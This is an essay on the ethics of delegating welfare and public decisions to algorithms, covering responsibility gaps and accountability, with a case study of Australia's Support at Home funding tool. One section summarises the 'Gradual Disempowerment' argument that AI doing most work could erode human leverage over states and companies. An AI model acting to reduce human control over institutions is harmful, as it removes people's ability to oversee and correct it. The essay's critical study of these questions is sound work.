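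It is less clear that the district hid its own role. Everybody knew that it had bought EVAAS and was dismissing teachers based on its scores. It gave those teachers a bad reason, but if giving a bad reason counts as laundering, then so do many ordinary dismissals. Rubel and colleagues can reply that the score's technical authority made the bad reason hard to challenge. That seems right, but it is a complaint about secrecy and complexity more than about a hidden decision-maker.

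The judge in the teachers' lawsuit drew much the same distinction. The teachers' union and several teachers sued the district in 2014. In May 2017 a federal judge allowed one of their claims to go to trial: that the district had denied them due process because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. SAS treated the workings of the model as a trade secret. The judge rejected the claim that the scores were too poor a measure to use at all, because the Constitution requires only a rational connection to a legitimate aim, and a crude measure can meet that standard. The two sides settled that October. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal fees. The teachers did make the district answer for its use of the scores, but it took three years and the support of a union. The court would not have helped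 them against a bad measure if they had been able to check their scores.

In a contrasting criminal case from Wisconsin, a judge sentencing Eric Loomis cited his conduct, his record and his score on COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. In 2016 the state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the score had not determined it, but required future reports to include warnings about the tool's limits. Rubel and colleagues see no laundering here, since the judge still had to give his own reasons, though they admit that he may have found those reasons after seeing the score. An official who follows the tool every time could therefore escape the charge of laundering rather easily by writing a paragraph of independent reasons.

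Their conditions do help in judging excuses that sound more modest. Uber's app tells drivers when to expect "surge" fares, the higher prices it charges at busy times. Drivers then head for the area, and their arrival helps to bring the fare back down. Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive, said that "the market is setting the price", but Uber had designed the pricing and sent the message. A minister who says that the system found someone ineligible is making the same excuse.

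### Someone to bear the weight

These arguments all start from a decision that went wrong, but the philosopher Christine Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that delegating a decision to an AI system can wrong someone even when the decision is right. She considers cases where a person already has a duty to someone in particular, as a judge has to a defendant or a doctor to a patient. The judge or doctor owes them what philosophers call recognition respect, the respect due to anyone simply as a moral agent, whatever their merits. On her view, when the decision is grave enough, this respect requires a person to understand what it will mean for the defendant's or patient's life, endorse it as their own and deliver it. An AI system cannot do this, so delegating the decision denies the defendant or patient that respect, even if every human expert would have reached the same result.

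She rejects the reply that a court run by AI would respect everyone equally because it would treat everyone alike, arguing that it would fail everyone alike. She also doubts that letting overseers override the machine would be enough, because overseers under pressure would rarely do so and the arrangement puts more distance between the decider and the person affected. She concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and leaves the choice of cases to public debate.

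The argument identifies a concern that discussions of accuracy leave out. Most people would think less of a doctor who had software send the news that a treatment had been refused. But Susienka compares the machine with an ideal official. A real official may sign sixty refusals a day without reading past the first page, and it's hard to see what recognition Colin gets from that signature. She also objects that a prediction from data only describes people similar to the person being judged, never that particular person. But a doctor's prognosis is also based on what happened to other patients, and patients don't usually feel insulted by it.

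The assumption of equal accuracy matters most. If the council's formula made half as many mistakes as its staff, leaving decisions to staff would deprive some applicants of care they need, and the dignity argument provides no standard for how many such losses to accept for the sake of recognition. The choice between accuracy and recognition may not arise very often, because Susienka describes the duty as endorsing the judgement and taking responsibility for it. A caseworker could do both after reading an algorithm's advice, provided she really could reject it.

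### Moral deskilling

Whether she could depends partly on her skill. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor borrowed the idea of deskilling from studies of factory work, where workers lost their craft as machines took over their tasks. Vallor follows Aristotle in treating moral judgement as a skill that people acquire by practice. If machines take over the decisions, people get less practice, and fewer of them will develop the judgement to decide well or to notice when the machine is wrong. In the home-care example, the assessors who remember arguing about cases like Colin's would retire and be replaced by people who had only ever entered ratings.

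Susienka argues that a judge who must pass a harsh sentence in person has to keep considering whether the law should be so harsh, and that a society that automates sentencing faces that question less often. Drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, she worries that citizens who never take part in such decisions will stop feeling responsible for what their society does.

The argument assumes that the lost work was good practice, which is doubtful. People improve a skill by finding out how their decisions turned out, but a caseworker who refuses someone seldom hears what happened next. Years of refusals under a tight budget may teach her to stop feeling bad about them. Vallor thought that technology could train moral skill as well as erode it. A council could use software for the obvious cases and give staff more time for the hard ones, though a council that bought the software to save money may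 prefer to have fewer staff. How much skill people lose is an empirical question.

### Good decisions that the public cannot follow

John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) is about how "algocracy", or government by algorithm, affects the public rather than officials. Danaher adapted the old question of why people who know better than others which policies are good shouldn't rule. The philosopher David Estlund answered that being right isn't enough, because a government also needs a justification that the governed could reasonably accept. Danaher replaced the experts with algorithms. If algorithms make better decisions than people do, governments have a good reason to rely on them, but the more they do so, the less of public life goes through procedures that people can understand and take part in. Government could therefore become less legitimate even if its results improve.

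This opacity bothered him more than the secret collection and use of data. A government can end secrecy by publishing, but that does not remove opacity if nobody can understand what it publishes. He thought people could refuse to use such systems, but only by giving up real benefits. He was not confident that human review or better tools for understanding the systems would solve the problem.

The strength of Danaher's argument depends on who has to understand a decision for it to be legitimate. Few voters could explain how their income tax is worked out, and almost none could assess a cancer drug. They rely on accountants, doctors, journalists and charities to do so for them. If that is good enough for tax, it should be good enough for an algorithm that outside experts can examine. By that standard the British liver score would be legitimate, although outsiders took years to expose its effect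 on the young, but a model that even its developers cannot explain would not be. Danaher's argument is therefore stronger against systems that no independent person can follow than against delegation in general, and few of the welfare systems now in dispute are of that kind.

### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and states serve human interests partly because they cannot run without people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, who can refuse to pay, fight or work. If AI systems come to do most of this work, governments and companies will depend less on people, and the pressure to treat them well will weaken even if no one intends that. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live off oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. Changes in the economy and the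 state would also reinforce each other, since companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to shape the laws.

A council that depends on forty assessors has to keep them willing to do the work. They can complain, resign, talk to a newspaper or quietly give Colin a 9 for supervision. If the council replaces them with a formula fed by online forms, it no longer faces that resistance, which no statute ever provided.

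But states look after people for reasons other than dependence on them. Governments already spend heavily on pensioners and on disabled people whose labour they do not need. Australia's disability scheme grew because voters cared about it, and because participants and their families vote. Kulveit and colleagues expect formal rights such as the vote to survive but lose much of their force, and this step in their argument has the least evidence so far. Their argument concerns whole societies in which AI has replaced most human work, so a decision tree that approves shower chairs provides very little evidence for or against it.

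### Decisions that a state may never delegate

If the danger grows with each delegation, one remedy is to mark off some decisions in advance. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, try to do this as part of a theory of what they call digital statecraft. They hold that a government may not delegate a decision, however capable the algorithm, if the decision does any of the following:

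- determines fundamental rights
- exercises coercive power
- has irreversible consequences
- requires moral judgement in context that nobody can fully specify beforehand

Some critics of delegation argue that a person must take part in making each moral or welfare decision, and that reviewing it afterwards is not enough. In their view, authority must be traceable to someone the public can punish, remove or overrule, and neither an algorithm nor a second AI system that checks it meets that requirement. They hold this view even though they accept that an algorithm may be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect and contest. They also expect the pressure to delegate to grow as systems improve, because it is harder to justify overruling a machine that is usually right.

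The criteria are very broad when applied to welfare. New Zealand's plan to suspend a benefit automatically when someone misses a review looks like coercion, and it may also be irreversible for a tenant who then loses her home. A speeding fine from a roadside camera also looks like coercion. The liver scheme is the hardest case. Someone further down the computer's list may die as a result, so the criteria, taken literally, would return the choice to a person, even though the scheme seems to have saved lives. Engin and colleagues leave the exact boundary in welfare to later work.

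Their answer to the most obvious objection is also flawed. The objection is that people wrote the rule, so decisions under it are human decisions. They reply that a prior rule is never adequate for decisions of this class. That is true by definition for decisions that meet the fourth criterion, but the other three don't guarantee it, because a decision can be coercive or irreversible and still follow from a rule that somebody specified completely. Colin's formula may be a bad rule, but it was complete, and the councillors who voted for it could answer for its effect on him.

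The paper is more persuasive about patterns across decisions. A set of decisions can disadvantage one group, as happened to younger liver patients, even when each decision looks acceptable and the person affected could have appealed it. Engin and colleagues say this calls for an institution that continuously monitors the overall results and has the power to correct them, rather than a person involved in each decision.

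### A claimed proof of impossibility

For Engin and colleagues, the right human presence can always restore accountability. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that beyond a certain point nothing can, short of making the machines less autonomous. Their theorem concerns groups of people and AI agents that influence one another. They ask whether anyone could divide responsibility for an outcome among the members in a way that meets four conditions:

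- Attributability: only members who causally affected the outcome get a share.
- Foreseeability: no member's share exceeds the probability that the member could have given to the outcome, knowing what they knew and did.
- Non-vacuity: at least one member gets more than a trivial share.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

They measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let a be the lowest such product in the group. The theorem applies when at least one person and one AI agent form a loop, in which each one's output eventually affects its own next input. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can then foresee its joint outcome with a probability above 1 − a. If the smallest loop has n members, their shares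 can add up to at most n × (1 − a). Completeness requires a total of 1, so the division is impossible whenever

a > 1 − 1/n

With three members, the limit is about 0.67. If a is 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility. Their shares then add up to at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

The algebra is fine, but the conditions are odd. Suppose a hunter fires into a wood, knowing there is a 5 per cent chance of hitting a walker, and hits one. Foreseeability caps his share of responsibility at 5 per cent. If nobody else contributed, the other 95 per cent is unassigned, even though no machine is involved. Under both the law and ordinary morality, he would be fully responsible for taking the risk. Only the assumption that the members' foresight always adds up to at least 1 rules out this result for systems below the proposed limit.

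The cap of 1 − a is doubtful too. It rests on how little people can know about what the AI agent believes, but people can predict an outcome without knowing any of the reasons for it. An official who has seen a program refuse 95 per cent of claims can foresee the next refusal very well. The cap also rises with the size of the loop, from 0.5 for two members to 0.9 for ten, because each new member adds its own allowance of responsibility. In this model, adding people makes it easier to hold people responsible, which is the reverse of what Thompson and Nissenbaum found.

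Even if the theorem were sound, it would not apply to the welfare systems in this dispute. Most of them turn an applicant's details into a decision with no feedback loop, and Tibebu and Shemtaga say that the result does not hold for one-way systems at any level of autonomy. A model that selects benefit claims for review could form a slow loop if its owners retrained it on the reviewers' findings, but the theorem assumes that mutual adjustment happens within a single round of decisions and settles into one stable outcome. The welfare systems also have far too little autonomy. A decision tree that follows the rules written into it scores close to 0. The paper's hospital example, in which AI agents diagnose patients and recommend treatment, scores 0.175 against a limit of 0.67, and those figures are invented. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems, but they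 acknowledge that this checks only whether the model is internally consistent.

The theorem also depends on applying a principle about blame to accountability, where it often doesn't hold. It may be unfair to blame people for what they could not foresee, but the law often holds them accountable for it, as Australia's disability law does with the chief executive.

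## The replies: responsibility can be assigned, or is sometimes better absent

Some philosophers reply to Matthias that machines leave no gap in responsibility. Others accept that machines sometimes leave one, and argue that we should occasionally welcome it. Both replies support the case for delegation, but it is hard to use both for the same decision.

### Accidents and drunk drivers

Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) denies most directly that a responsibility gap exists. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument as a dilemma. If a machine harms someone and we can trace the harm to a responsible person, there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine cannot deserve blame, then nobody deserves it, as with a death by lightning, and the demand for a culprit is a mistake.

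The comparison with lightning leaves out a condition in Johannes Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap, which Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) use in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*. The condition is that a person who had done the same thing would have been responsible. A caseworker who refused Colin because she had carelessly misread his file would be to blame, but perhaps nobody is to blame if a trained model refuses him for an equally bad reason. Tigard can insist that no blame is missing because none was due, but Colin no longer has a person who owes him an answer.

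Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), challenges people who believe in these gaps to say exactly when they arise and why they matter. One reason to worry is that people check their work when they expect to be blamed for mistakes. But fines and compensation claims also give them a reason to check, and an agency can be legally liable for both even if no one is found blameworthy. So Königs may be right that the absence of blame matters less than it seems, provided someone does impose the fines.

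*Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) argues that every supposed responsibility gap is one of two familiar cases. Either the harm was an accident and nobody did wrong, or someone is indirectly to blame. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is still to blame because he could have stayed sober.

Indirect blame explains how people can answer for an outcome they did not foresee. A councillor who voted for the home-care formula had never heard of Colin and had no control over the formula on the day he applied. If she is to blame, it is for her earlier choice of a method for deciding thousands of applications. She knew that any such method gets some of them wrong, and she could have asked for a trial on past cases first.

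Ezio Di Nucci, whose argument Danaher discusses, goes further and claims that people who delegate a decision to a machine keep all their responsibility for the result. If a hospital's managers divide the budget among treatments themselves, they are responsible for the division, and he sees no reason why that should change if they let a machine do it. His argument is persuasive about the division as a whole, but less so about one patient's loss from a fault that the managers had tested for and the supplier had concealed. The managers still chose to rely on the machine, but their care in making that choice is a reason to doubt that they are fully responsible for the loss.

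### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the argument about blame distracts from a more practical problem, which they call a control gap. Moral control, in their terms, is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A control gap exists when a machine or organisation affects people but lacks the moral control it should have, or at least imitate. The council's formula determines whether Colin gets care, but it cannot take into account that police found him on a dual carriageway last Tuesday.

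They argue for a duty to close such gaps and suggest four ways: making the artificial agent a moral agent, giving people meaningful control over it, safety engineering, and social control. For a formula, human control is probably the easiest, since the council could let assessors send unusual cases to a colleague with the power to decide them.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny that any blame is missing, but they concede to the critics that a system without enough moral control exposes people to unacceptable risks. A later article, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), divides the old concept of a responsibility gap into epistemic responsibility gaps, which concern what people can know about responsibility, and control misalignments. The case of the finance officer who picked Colin's threshold might involve an epistemic gap if nobody recorded what she knew.

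### Responsibility without fault

Goetze's *Mind the Gap* (2022) accepts that sometimes nobody is to blame for what an autonomous system does, and argues that some people should answer for it anyway. Suppose a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. We expect the parents to apologise, make sure the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up, even if they did nothing wrong. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger might, we would think they had misunderstood something about being a parent. Goetze calls this vicarious responsibility and argues that computing professionals have it for the systems they design.

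An earlier article, Goetze's *Moral entanglement* (2021), distinguishes three senses of taking responsibility: accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling them. The parents need not accept fault, but they should take on the job of putting things right and do it. The argument seems to fit a council at least as well as a programmer, because the council refuses people in its own name. A council that had tested its formula carefully might truthfully say it was not at fault for refusing Colin care, but it would still owe his family an apology, a fresh assessment and the care he had missed. Similarly, a minister who accepts the job may have to answer for decisions she neither made nor foresaw.

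Goetze criticises proposals to rely on strict liability, the legal rule that makes people pay for some harms even when they are not at fault. The rule determines who pays, but not whether they are morally responsible. But compensation may matter more than moral responsibility to someone who has lost months of care.

### Committees have gaps too

Human decisions can produce the same difficulty. Suppose the council appoints a panel of three people to decide whether to give a firm the contract for its care visits. The panel awards the contract if a majority finds the firm safe and a majority finds it affordable.

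| Panel member | Safe? | Affordable? | Would award the contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brian | Yes | No | No |
| Carys | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

The firm passes both tests and gets the contract, although only Asha would have chosen it. If its carers then neglect someone, Brian can say he would have refused the firm on cost, and Carys can say she voted against it on safety. Asha wanted the firm hired, but her votes alone could not have secured the contract.

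Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a version in which every member would have refused. The same would happen here if the panel added a third test, such as experience, which only Asha thought the firm failed. The firm would then pass each test by two votes to one and win the contract, though nobody on the panel wanted it to.

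Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proved in 2018 that ruling out such gaps limits which procedures a group can use. Because a member can hardly ever guarantee in votes of this kind that the group will avoid a particular outcome, they count a member as able to have done otherwise if she did not take the action most effective in preventing it. They define fragmentation as different people being responsible for different aspects of the outcome, as when one member answers for the finding on safety and another for the finding on cost. As Jiang and Naumov report the theorem, any procedure in settings like the discursive dilemma that has neither gaps nor fragmentation must be a dictatorship, in which one member determines the group's decision. The theorem does not rule out a procedure that avoids gaps but allows fragmentation.

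It also covers only that kind of vote, as Jiang and Naumov (2025) point out in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*. They study procedures in which people decide one after another, each knowing the earlier choices. Under many of these, exactly one person is responsible whenever something goes wrong. But checking a large procedure for responsibility gaps is computationally very hard, and having people decide in sequence does not always remove the gaps.

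Their example of a gap that remains is clemency for prisoners on death row. In many US states, both a board and the governor must support clemency. If the board refuses, the governor cannot overrule it. The board could not have guaranteed the prisoner's life either, because the governor might have refused. So if people are responsible only when they could have guaranteed a different outcome, neither is responsible for the execution of an innocent prisoner.

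That standard is very strict. *Higher-Order Responsibility* partly compensates for this with second-order responsibility, which is responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible. If the board had supported clemency, the governor could have saved the prisoner and would have been responsible for refusing. The board therefore has second-order responsibility. Jiang and Naumov prove that when n people act once each in a fixed order and cause an avoidable harm, at least one of them is responsible at some level from the first to the nth. In Colin's case, the responsible person might be a manager who could have assigned someone to check the weights but did not.

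These results weaken the case for returning decisions to panels, but they do not show that the formula is justified. If the councillors held separate votes on the weights and the threshold, they could have adopted a formula that none of them would have chosen, and the software would then apply it to everyone.

### Responsible on paper

Even if we can always trace responsibility to someone, that person may not have to answer for the decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the responsibility gap is four separate problems, which Danaher lists as culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and taking active responsibility. Tracing the blame to a councillor deals with culpability, but public accountability also needs the kind of forum Bovens described, one that can question her and act on her answers.

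Goetze shows the difference with an example from computing. Computing's professional associations have codes of ethics, but they rarely censure members, and an expelled member can keep working. In medicine, a finding of malpractice can end a career. Vicarious responsibility has a similar weakness in public administration. The cousin's family is watching the parents at the dinner, but Colin's family would have to learn that the weights exist, find out who chose them and persuade someone with power to ask about the choice.

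Tigard could accept all of this, as could Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, since their main arguments are about whether anyone deserves blame. But a government that relies on their arguments still has to show who will ask the questions and what happens if the answers are bad.

### Relief from tragic choices

Danaher himself thinks some responsibility gaps are worth having. He defines a tragic choice as one in which obligations or values conflict and the person deciding must sacrifice one, so any decision leaves something to regret. Doctors who had to allocate ventilators early in the Covid-19 pandemic faced such choices.

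He borrows Bernard Williams's idea that moral conflicts are more like conflicts of desire than conflicts of belief. A man who believes he married on a Friday drops the belief when a calendar shows it was a Saturday. But if he spends the summer in Aruba instead of New York, he may still wish he had seen New York. Similarly, a doctor who can save only one of two patients may still feel the duty to the one who died.

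On Danaher's account, people cope with tragic choices in three ways:

- They persuade themselves that there was no real conflict. This spares them guilt, but only while they avoid the truth.
- They decide and accept responsibility. This develops moral character, but other people may punish them for a choice that had no right answer.
- They get someone else to decide. This may only move the distress, as when Facebook's content moderators look at traumatic material so that users don't have to.

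He assumes that present machines feel no distress, so they can take on the burden without suffering from it. But people get this relief only if they accept the gap. If a hospital still expects its doctors to feel responsible for what the machine chose, the doctors have gained little. So he thinks we should stop expecting anyone to take responsibility for the outcomes of some tragic choices. He restricts the argument to reliable systems that take account of the competing values, and warns that people who delegate too often may lose their capacity for moral judgement.

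A lottery would also spare the doctors, and Danaher would use one when the claims are evenly balanced. He prefers a machine when the claims are uneven and someone has to weigh them, as in dividing money among hospitals. He answers Di Nucci by comparing the machine to an arbitrator. If two farmers ask an arbitrator to divide a disputed field, their responsibility for asking is separate from responsibility for how the arbitrator divides it.

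Simple rules give less of this relief. The council's formula lets the assessor avoid the conflict between bodily dependence and danger, but the councillors had to face it when they set the weights. Danaher accepts that algorithms can expose trade-offs that human decision-makers would have fudged. He replies that designers can build systems that do not reveal how they weigh the competing values, and that this opacity is sometimes an advantage.

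This is a surprising answer from someone who argued in 2016 that opaque algorithms threatened the legitimacy of government. Opacity would also remove one of the best arguments for using algorithms, which is that outsiders can inspect them. An opaque liver score might have been easier on its designers, but younger patients would have found it much harder to challenge.

### Keeping officials out of wrongdoing

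Munch and colleagues defend some responsibility gaps for a different reason, one that holds even when there is no dilemma and nobody feels guilty. They imagine a government choosing between human officials and an AI system to decide claims for a new benefit. Both make the same number and kinds of mistakes, so equally many people go without money they are owed. When an official makes a mistake, the official has done wrong in addition to the applicant losing money, whereas if the AI system creates a responsibility gap, there is only the applicant's loss.

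Doing wrong is bad for the official partly because it can lead to blame, guilt and punishment. Munch and colleagues argue that it is also bad for the official in itself, using a case inspired by the philosopher Victor Tadros. Anna and Dora both die in a fight that one of them started while the other only defended herself. Only Anna's parent will see the evidence of who started it. They say the parent should still hope that Anna was not the attacker, although the answer can no longer affect her. If so, doing wrong makes a person's life go worse, whatever its consequences.

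One objection is that automation also deprives officials of the good they do when they decide correctly. Munch and colleagues reply with a calculation. Suppose being responsible for a correct decision is worth 10 and being responsible for a wrong one −10. For officials who are right four times in ten, the average value of a decision is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2. If a machine decides and nobody is responsible for it, the value is 0, which is better.

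But few agencies would keep officials who were wrong more often than right. If officials are right nine times in ten, the average is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, and by the same calculation, keeping them is better. The result would reverse only if a wrong decision counted more than nine times as much as a correct one. Munch and colleagues think wrong decisions can count for more, and give the example of a recruiter who rejects a candidate out of racial prejudice. That seems right for prejudice, but it is harder to believe that one misread payslip outweighs nine correct payments in a clerk's life.

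They conclude only that there is some reason to prefer automation, which other reasons may outweigh, and they allow that avoiding responsibility gaps may be best in most real cases. They also assume that these gaps exist and that a government can create them on purpose. If Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are right that the people who chose the system can be blamed, automation may only move the wrongdoing from the clerks to a minister.

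The two replies conflict over whether machines can leave harms for which nobody is responsible. Danaher accepts the critics' claim that they can, as do Munch and colleagues, but Tigard denies it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues both that autonomous systems need not cause a responsibility gap and that such a gap is not necessarily a problem. These arguments are consistent if the second is a fallback for cases where the first fails. But a government that assures parliament that someone is responsible for every refused application cannot consistently tell an applicant that nobody is responsible for refusing hers.

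### The person refused

In Munch and colleagues' example, the change does not help the person refused. She is as likely as before to lose money she is owed, and now she can hold nobody responsible. They acknowledge that knowing who is responsible can help victims get redress and an explanation, and can help prevent the same mistake from being repeated. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* starts from the victims and considers how they can make sense of a harm for which nobody is responsible. Part of the answer concerns what philosophers call reactive attitudes, such as resentment. The dignity argument also applies here, since a responsibility gap leaves nobody to endorse the refusal as their own.

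Danaher wants an open discussion of whether a decision really is tragic before anyone delegates it. He also suggests that social insurance funds could compensate people for serious and unexpected harm. Such a fund might pay for Colin's missed care without anyone proving fault, and would probably be quicker than a lawsuit. But it would leave the refusal unexplained and the weights unchanged, and an agency that does not pay for its own mistakes has less reason to look for them.

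The discussion would also have to include people other than the officials who stand to gain the relief, because those officials have a reason to see a choice as tragic when it is not. A doctor with two patients and one ventilator cannot get another in time. But the council could give care to both Ruth and Colin if it lowered its threshold to 5.5 and found the money. Calabresi and Bobbitt feared that people would stop seeing alternatives of this kind. And when a computer calculates someone's benefit wrongly, the choice is not tragic, because there was a right answer and the agency missed it.

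## Australia's home-care algorithm, which assessors may not override

Australia's Support at Home programme, which began paying for older people's care in their own homes on 1 November 2025, is a real version of the council's formula. An assessor interviews the applicant, an algorithm sets the level of funding, and the assessor may not change it. Both sides of the dispute can cite this case. The government says the algorithm replaced a system in which people with similar needs got very different amounts of help, but trained assessors now have to issue decisions that some of them believe are wrong.

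### From the interview to the money

The assessor works through a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool, which covers mobility, cognition, daily living and the applicant's wider circumstances, according to Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care*. It includes 11 clinically validated tests, which the assessor uses as needed. Completing the questionnaire can take up to three hours for someone with complex needs, officials told a Senate hearing in 2026, though about 24 per cent of assessments happen over the phone (The Medical Republic, *What are human assessors good for*).

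The algorithm then works in three layers, which officials describe in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of emails and briefing papers released under freedom of information law. The first layer covers what the person can do, and the second covers how well their existing help meets their needs. The third adds "compounding factors", which make one person's care more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help. Regression equations, formulas with weights fitted to data, calculate the effect of these factors. The result is one of eight funding levels, a place in a separate programme for people who need less help, or nothing. A second algorithm sets the person's priority in the queue, as SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) explains.

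The lowest level of home-care funding is A$10,731 a year and the highest is A$78,106, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. If the algorithm places someone one level too low, they lose between about A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

Assessors can also type notes in their own words, but the algorithm does not use them. Julia Atkinson, a department official, told the Senate hearing that including them was "not practical", though the notes help the assessor write a support plan afterwards. A note about the police finding Colin on a dual carriageway could therefore affect what he spent his funding on but not how much he got, unless an answer to one of the fixed questions recorded the same danger.

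The Hindustan Times article also explains why the formula's quality is hard to judge. The best way to build one is to assess many people, record the care they then receive and check how well they do. There is no public evidence that the department did this. Instead, experts estimated people's support needs from their assessment answers, and experts can disagree. The article adds that errors in the 11 tests compound when the algorithm combines them. Those errors might instead partly cancel out, and only data on people's outcomes would show which happens.

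### How the override disappeared

Work on the tool began in 2020. In 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors practised on actors playing older people. Assessors could override the tool's result at that stage. A larger trial followed in April 2023 and produced 22,002 assessments of real applicants.

The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether the data from this larger trial were good enough to build a classification system. Taylor Fry noted that assessors had hardly used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial. It advised running such a system for a period before using it to determine anyone's funding. It understood that further testing would help the department decide how far a person should keep the final say. Its review did not cover whether the algorithm would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

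Officials at the Senate hearing said ministers decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Anika Wells, then the aged care minister, said in *New tool to improve aged care assessments* that the tool came into use on 1 July 2024, more than a year before Support at Home began. Assessors had expected to be able to apply clinical judgement to its results, according to HelloCare (2026), and the override was then removed without a public announcement.

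The department's papers show that the explanation came late. On 31 October 2025, the day before the programme began, the department planned to release a new edition of the assessors' manual and prepared talking points for phone calls to assessors' employers. Assessors could still override the tool to recommend residential care or certain short-term help, such as end-of-life care, but they could not move somebody from level 3 to level 4. The reasons in the talking points were that the restriction would make outcomes consistent and that the Aged Care Rules did not allow any other level.

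The papers also include a suggested answer for anyone who asked how the department knew the algorithm would get the right result, which was that the department had built it on data from over 22,000 assessments. Taylor Fry had reviewed those data but had not examined whether the system could work without a human decision-maker. According to *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, published by The Nationals, an opposition party, officials later confirmed to senators that the version now in use had not gone through a live trial.

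### The case for a fixed result

Greg Pugh, the official in charge of home support, told the hearing that the old system "wasn't working". Assessors had so much discretion that people with similar clinical needs got very different outcomes, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20 to 25 per cent of packages were at level four, then the highest, but in some jurisdictions it was as high as 60 per cent. He added that some people had received more than they needed and that A$4 billion had built up unspent in their packages.

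The regional shares support him, though they do not compare people with the same needs. One region's applicants may have been frailer than another's, but only a very large difference in health would explain a gap of that size. The unspent money is weaker evidence, because people also leave money unspent when they cannot find anyone to provide the care. When an MP complained of a A$1.4 billion underspend in the last financial year, the aged care minister, Sam Rae, mainly blamed providers' limited capacity, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC story.

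Rae also credits the tool with shortening waits. HelloCare's *Robo aged care?* (2026) reports him as saying that waits for an assessment had fallen from as long as 10 months to consistently under one month. But the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* gives an average wait of 53.5 days in October 2025, before Support at Home began, so the typical wait fell by much less than his comparison suggests. Some of the reduction may also come from merging three assessment arrangements into one. The ban on overrides probably saves little time, since an assessor still has to interview everybody.

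The better argument for the ban is consistency. Some assessors would raise people's levels more readily than others, which would bring back the variation that a formula removes. But the department could have reduced that problem without a ban. Its software already prompts assessors for a reason whenever they override a result, so the department could have compared assessors and questioned those who overrode results unusually often.

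### "To run the algorithm"

The law gives the final decision to an assessment delegate, who is either an assessor or a colleague with the legal power to approve care. David Pocock, an independent senator, asked what the point of delegates was if they could not change the result. Atkinson answered that a delegate provides "a point of check and balance" by making sure the assessor has filled in the tool properly. "The decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm," she said, and to confirm that the answers describe the person accurately.

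This division of work is coherent. A tax official also establishes someone's income and then applies a rate that parliament chose. But the delegate has no remedy when every answer is accurate and the result is still absurd. When newspapers took up such cases, the department replied that the algorithm relies on what assessors enter. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that Monique Ryan, an independent MP, objected that an assessor's input might be right and the output entirely wrong. The department did not name any assessor, but its answer puts assessors at risk of becoming a moral crumple zone, blamed for results they cannot correct.

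The ban also deprived the department of information. Its officials could not tell the Senate how many times delegates had challenged a result. The department planned to monitor the override function, but partly to work with organisations whose assessors used it outside the permitted cases. If assessors had been allowed to record their disagreement, even without the power to change the result, the department could have seen which kinds of applicant the formula handled badly.

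### Requests for review

People who disagree with their level have 28 days to ask the department to reconsider. At the Senate hearing, Pugh said there had been about 800 requests since November. The department had finalised 181 of them and changed the decision in 24, or 13 per cent.

Later figures look worse for the tool. Officials confirmed 989 requests in the first five months, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25, according to the opposition MP David Batt in *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*. That is about 198 a month instead of 14. While the Senate was considering a bill to restore the override, Aged Care Guide reported these outcomes:

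| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Department kept the decision | 92 |
| Department varied the decision or set it aside | 132 |
| Applicant withdrew the request | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |

Twenty-four per cent of all 541 review requests succeeded, or 59 per cent of the 224 that ended in a ruling. Neither figure is the tool's error rate, because people choose whether to ask for a review and most of those who accept their level never do.

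The reviews may also fail to correct errors in the formula itself, which matter most in this dispute. The Aged Care Rules fix the criteria for each level. If reviewers have to apply those criteria, they can correct a wrong answer about whether someone can climb stairs, but they cannot decide that the formula gives stairs too little weight. A family would also struggle to argue that the weight is too low without knowing how the formula had reached its result.

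### A year of scrutiny

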